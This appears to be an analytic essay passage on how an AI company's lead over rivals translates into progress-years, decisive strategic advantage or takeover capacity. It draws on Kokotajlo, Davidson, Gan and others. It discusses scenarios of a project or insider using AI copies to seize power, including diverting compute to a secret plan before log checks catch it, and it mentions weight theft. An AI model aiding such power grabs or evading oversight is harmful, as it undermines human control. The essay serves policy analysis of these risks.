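We can't tell from the small gains at OpenAI whether σ is 0.5 or 2, because with labor multiplied by 1.67, the formula gives similar multipliers for both, 1.25 and 1.31 respectively. Small gains now are also compatible with large ones later. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but guessed about 20 times for the hypothetical AutomatedCorp.

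For a company whose unreleased model is like Anthropic's in late 2026, a multiplier of 2 is therefore a better choice than 5.1. The six-month lead then amounts to one progress-year instead of 2.6. The higher multiplier would apply only if the model could carry a project from one experiment to the next without waiting for anyone.

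## Compare the leader with rivals who also have AI

Progress-years alone do not show how far ahead the company in the running example is, because its rivals also make progress. If the company and its nearest rival both make 2.6 progress-years during the six months, the company's lead does not grow. Labor-years have the same limitation. The company's 73,000 expert labor-years are a huge advantage over a rival with 1,000 human researchers and no AI, but no advantage over one that runs 30,000 equally good AI copies.

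### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked whether a single AI project could become strong enough to take over the world even if AI improved gradually and many groups shared in the progress. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become that strong, whether or not it chose to take over.

Kokotajlo begins his argument by imagining that countries' ability to wage war were rated like chess players, using Elo scores. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete too. In a dogfight against planes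 30 years older, modern planes would be limited only by their ammunition. He also thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910.

These comparisons are less clear than they look. Germany's tanks would have needed fuel and spare parts, and the world of 1910 did not make enough of them. Better weapons don't always win. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with far more modern weapons than the Taliban had, but the Taliban were back in power 20 years later. Still, it is plausible that a 30-year lead would often decide a conventional war between industrial countries.

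Kokotajlo then applies a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. At that pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would contain as much progress as 30 years did before. He describes a leading project whose lead has narrowed to six months and compares this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But the multiplication gives

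0.5 × 10 = 5 years and 0.5 × 100 = 50 years,

so his range is three times too high. A six-month lead is worth 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as before. At the running example's 5.1, it is worth 2.6.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how one project could stay ahead even when the rest of the world together discovers more. In the model, each project publishes some of its discoveries and hoards the rest. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the largest private hoard has the most ideas in total and can use them to make further discoveries faster. He also argued that leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as common just because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

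### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later retracted the argument. He had confused a lead in ideas, the number of ideas the leader has and the rival lacks, with a lead in calendar time. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a lead of 100 ideas lasts a tenth as long. In the running example, progress-years measure the lead in ideas.

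He illustrates the difference with two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. Suppose each accelerates at 3 meters per second every second until it reaches 30 meters per second. When the second car starts, the first is 13.5 meters ahead. Once both are at full speed, the gap is 90 meters, but the second car still passes every signpost three seconds after the first. Similarly, when two AI projects keep all their ideas to themselves, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

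Real projects also use ideas that others publish. Kokotajlo considers a leader that discovers only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public sources, which its rival can use too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 new ideas are published each year, and that the leader discovers 10 more in secret and the rival 9. If the leader is 100 ideas ahead, the rival gains 99 a year and needs about a year to reach the leader's current total. Then all research becomes ten times as fast. After a year, the leader is 110 ideas ahead, but the rival now gains 990 a year and needs less than six weeks to reach the leader's current total.

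The historical comparison assumed that a project could keep a lead of up to three years while everything sped up. Kokotajlo concluded that if most ideas are public, keeping that lead is almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He thought this correction nearly reversed the original argument's conclusion. The exception was a company that does about 30 percent of the important research when the acceleration begins, which he thought would probably have a decisive advantage. An AI workforce could bring a company closer to that case, because discoveries made by its AI copies stay inside the company unless the company releases them.

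### Which lead gives power?

One reader of the retraction asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. In a battle, it hardly matters that the losing side would have had equally good weapons three months later. Kokotajlo answered that this might be so, but he wanted evidence that the number of years needed for a decisive lead had fallen as the pace of discovery rose.

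The same calendar lead gives a larger economic advantage when growth is faster. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) says that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and that with advanced AI and robots the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks. If two economies grow in the same way but one is six months ahead, the leader is about 1 percent larger when output doubles every 30 years and 64 times as large when it doubles every month.

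Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point about weapons in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. But someone must build the weapons before a lead in AI ideas can help win a battle, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expresses doubt that even very rapid AI improvements would give the leader world domination.

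The other reply to the retraction is that leaks may not speed up along with research. If research goes 100 times as fast but a spy still needs a year to obtain a design and send it home, the design is 100 progress-years out of date when it arrives. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the fact that leads automatically shrink in calendar time.

Kokotajlo and Davidson returned to the question in 2025, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Kokotajlo argued that engineers who take apart a foreign product still work at human speed, however fast its inventors worked. Davidson asked why AI would speed up inventing a product but not copying it, when the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo had been imagining a country with very advanced AI and rivals with none, and he agreed that if the rivals had equally good AI,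 copying might speed up almost as much as research.

Their remaining disagreement was about rivals a few months behind. In the very fast scenario they discussed, Davidson estimated that six months would be equivalent to 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He accepted that copying could be too slow in that case. Kokotajlo added that even a rival who copied a product in a month or two would probably find it already obsolete. This time he multiplied correctly, comparing six months at 100 times the normal pace to a 50-year military lead.

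### The running example

The company starts six months ahead at the pace of its human staff, or 0.5 progress-years. Suppose that for the next six months it advances at 5.1 times that pace, while its nearest rival has weaker AI and advances at 2 times. The lead becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × 5.1 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.05 progress-years.

If the rival continues at 2 times the human pace, it needs 2.05 ÷ 2 = 1.03 years, or about 12 months, to reach the leader's current position. If it switches to 5.1 times immediately, it needs under five months. The table repeats the calculation for other rivals.

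| Rival's multiplier during the six months | Lead afterwards, in progress-years | Months to cover it at the same multiplier | Months to cover it at 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 31 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The last row gives Kokotajlo's correction in numbers. If both companies speed up equally from the start, the lead stays at half a progress-year, but the rival can now cover it in about five weeks instead of six months.

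The rival in the second row has a multiplier of 2 throughout, which is a strong assumption. It reaches the leader's starting point after three months. If its AI is then as good as the leader's was at that point, and it has as many chips, its multiplier should also rise to 5.1. By the end of the six months it would be 1.3 progress-years behind, which it could cover in three months. The two companies would then stay three months apart, like the two cars. The lead in time would grow to 12 months only if something other than the head start slowed the rival.

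Lower multipliers, like those measured at real companies in 2026, also make the result less dramatic. If the leader advances at 2 times the human pace and the rival at 1.5, the lead after six months is 0.75 progress-years, and the rival needs six months to cover it.

### Chips

Most obviously, a shortage of chips could hold a rival back. Suppose the rival has the same model and human staff as the leader but only a third as many chips. It can run 10,000 copies instead of 30,000, and a third as many experiments. The same formulas (with λ = 0.5, σ = 0.8 and equal weights for labor and compute) give it a multiplier of 1.9. The rival could therefore fall further behind even with a model as good as the leader's.

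The relevant comparison is between projects rather than countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which the United States has five times as much computing power as China but stays only three to six months ahead. American chips are spread over many companies. Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China pools 10 percent of the world's total in one national project, which *AI 2027* describes as about as much as a single top American company has.

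Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts more weight on the national totals. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. It thinks the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 if it enforced export controls better and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies, but its argument about experiments is consistent with the calculation above, in which the rival with fewer chips falls behind despite having the same model.

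### Secrecy, copying and theft

A leader that wants to keep its ideas from rivals has to be careful about what it sells and announces. Davidson notes that OpenAI made models like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph showing that it did better when it used more computing to answer. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its output. Davidson thinks a country could stop such copying only with a large, coordinated government effort, because its companies would be competing to sell their technology abroad.

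Secrecy also costs money. Kokotajlo's original argument relied on investors or a wealthy parent company to support a project that sold nothing. His example was DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year. Few parent companies could afford yearly losses of around $50 billion, the amount OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026. A company can sell access to an older or restricted model and keep its best one for research, but serving customers still takes up chips.

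Some rivals copy without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train on them. It says this gives them nearly the same abilities at a fraction of the cost. A rival could also steal a model's weights, as China does in *AI 2027*. *Against racing to AGI* points out that less ambitious thefts could also eliminate much of a lead, though AI might help companies defend themselves. Kokotajlo expects spying to decline once only AI systems know the important secrets, because spies would have no human insiders left to recruit. Davidson agrees but thinks spying was never the main way technology spread.

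A rival that stole the leader's weights would gain the leader's model in a day, but not the leader's chips. It would also still have to reproduce or steal whatever else the leader's copies of the model had produced, such as weapon designs.

### Is it easier to follow?

A follower can skip the leader's mistakes and aim straight for what worked. Davidson gives the example of China and Japan, which grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. If following is easier, a rival should need less than 2.05 progress-years of its own work to close a gap of that size.

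The economist Li Gan puts this into a formula. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances by its own research at a speed a, and copying closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in

T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying at first, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. A follower that seems to keep up easily may therefore be further behind than its lag suggests. If the follower had as many chips as the leader and did not copy at all, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the six- and 12-month targets from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than from measurements.

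Suppose the rival in the running example gets its multiplier of 2 only from its own research and also copies at Gan's rate of 10.6 percent a month. After six months the leader is 1.4 progress-years ahead instead of 2.05, and the rival needs about 6 months to cover the distance instead of 12. If both multipliers stayed the same, the lead could never exceed about 2.4 progress-years, because at that distance the rival would copy as much each month as the leader gained.

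Gan also shows that a lead can shrink in time while staying the same in capability. If both countries agree to pause development but keep building data centers, the gap between their models stays fixed. A follower that secretly broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months because it would have many more chips.

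### Finishing before others can respond

A rival's progress matters less if the leader only has to complete a particular task. Suppose the task is a search for security flaws, which many AI copies can share, and it takes 10,000 expert labor-years. The company in the example, which gets 73,000 expert labor-years in six months, would finish in about 25 days. A rival with a tenth as much labor would need more than eight months. Even if that rival later caught up completely, it could not undo what the leader had already done.

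Anthropic reports a defensive case of this kind, in which the makers of the Firefox web browser used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Users who installed those fixes will still benefit from them when other companies release equally capable models. An attacker with the same head start could have exploited the bugs before anyone else knew about them.

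What matters for such a task is how long others take to respond, which may be much less than the time they need to match the leader's AI. They have to notice what is happening and then do something about it. In Gan's model, a country that has paused can keep its lead over a secret violator only if

time to detect the violation + time to restart < time the violator needs to catch up.

On the first day of the pause, a violator needs 12 months to catch up, so a country that takes ten months to discover a violation is safe. A year later, the violator needs only 8.6 months, so the country is no longer safe. Gan adds that overtaking a paused leader may not matter unless the violator can use its temporary advantage. In his main scenario, the original leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced AI first.

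Tasks that depend on other people's cooperation are harder to finish in time. Davidson points out that ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company with a large enough lead could get around ASML by hiring its staff, paying its suppliers or hacking it. Each of these would take time and could alert others.

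An insider may not need any lead over other companies' AI. Kokotajlo says he is more worried about a company gaining control of a government through lobbying, activism and trickery than about a company fighting one. In the running example, an insider who diverts 1 percent of the copies gets 730 expert labor-years in six months. If a plan took 500 labor-years and the copies could work on it in parallel, they would finish it in about four months. A rival company that caught up in the fifth month would be too late to prevent it, but a colleague who checked the computer logs in the first week might be in time.
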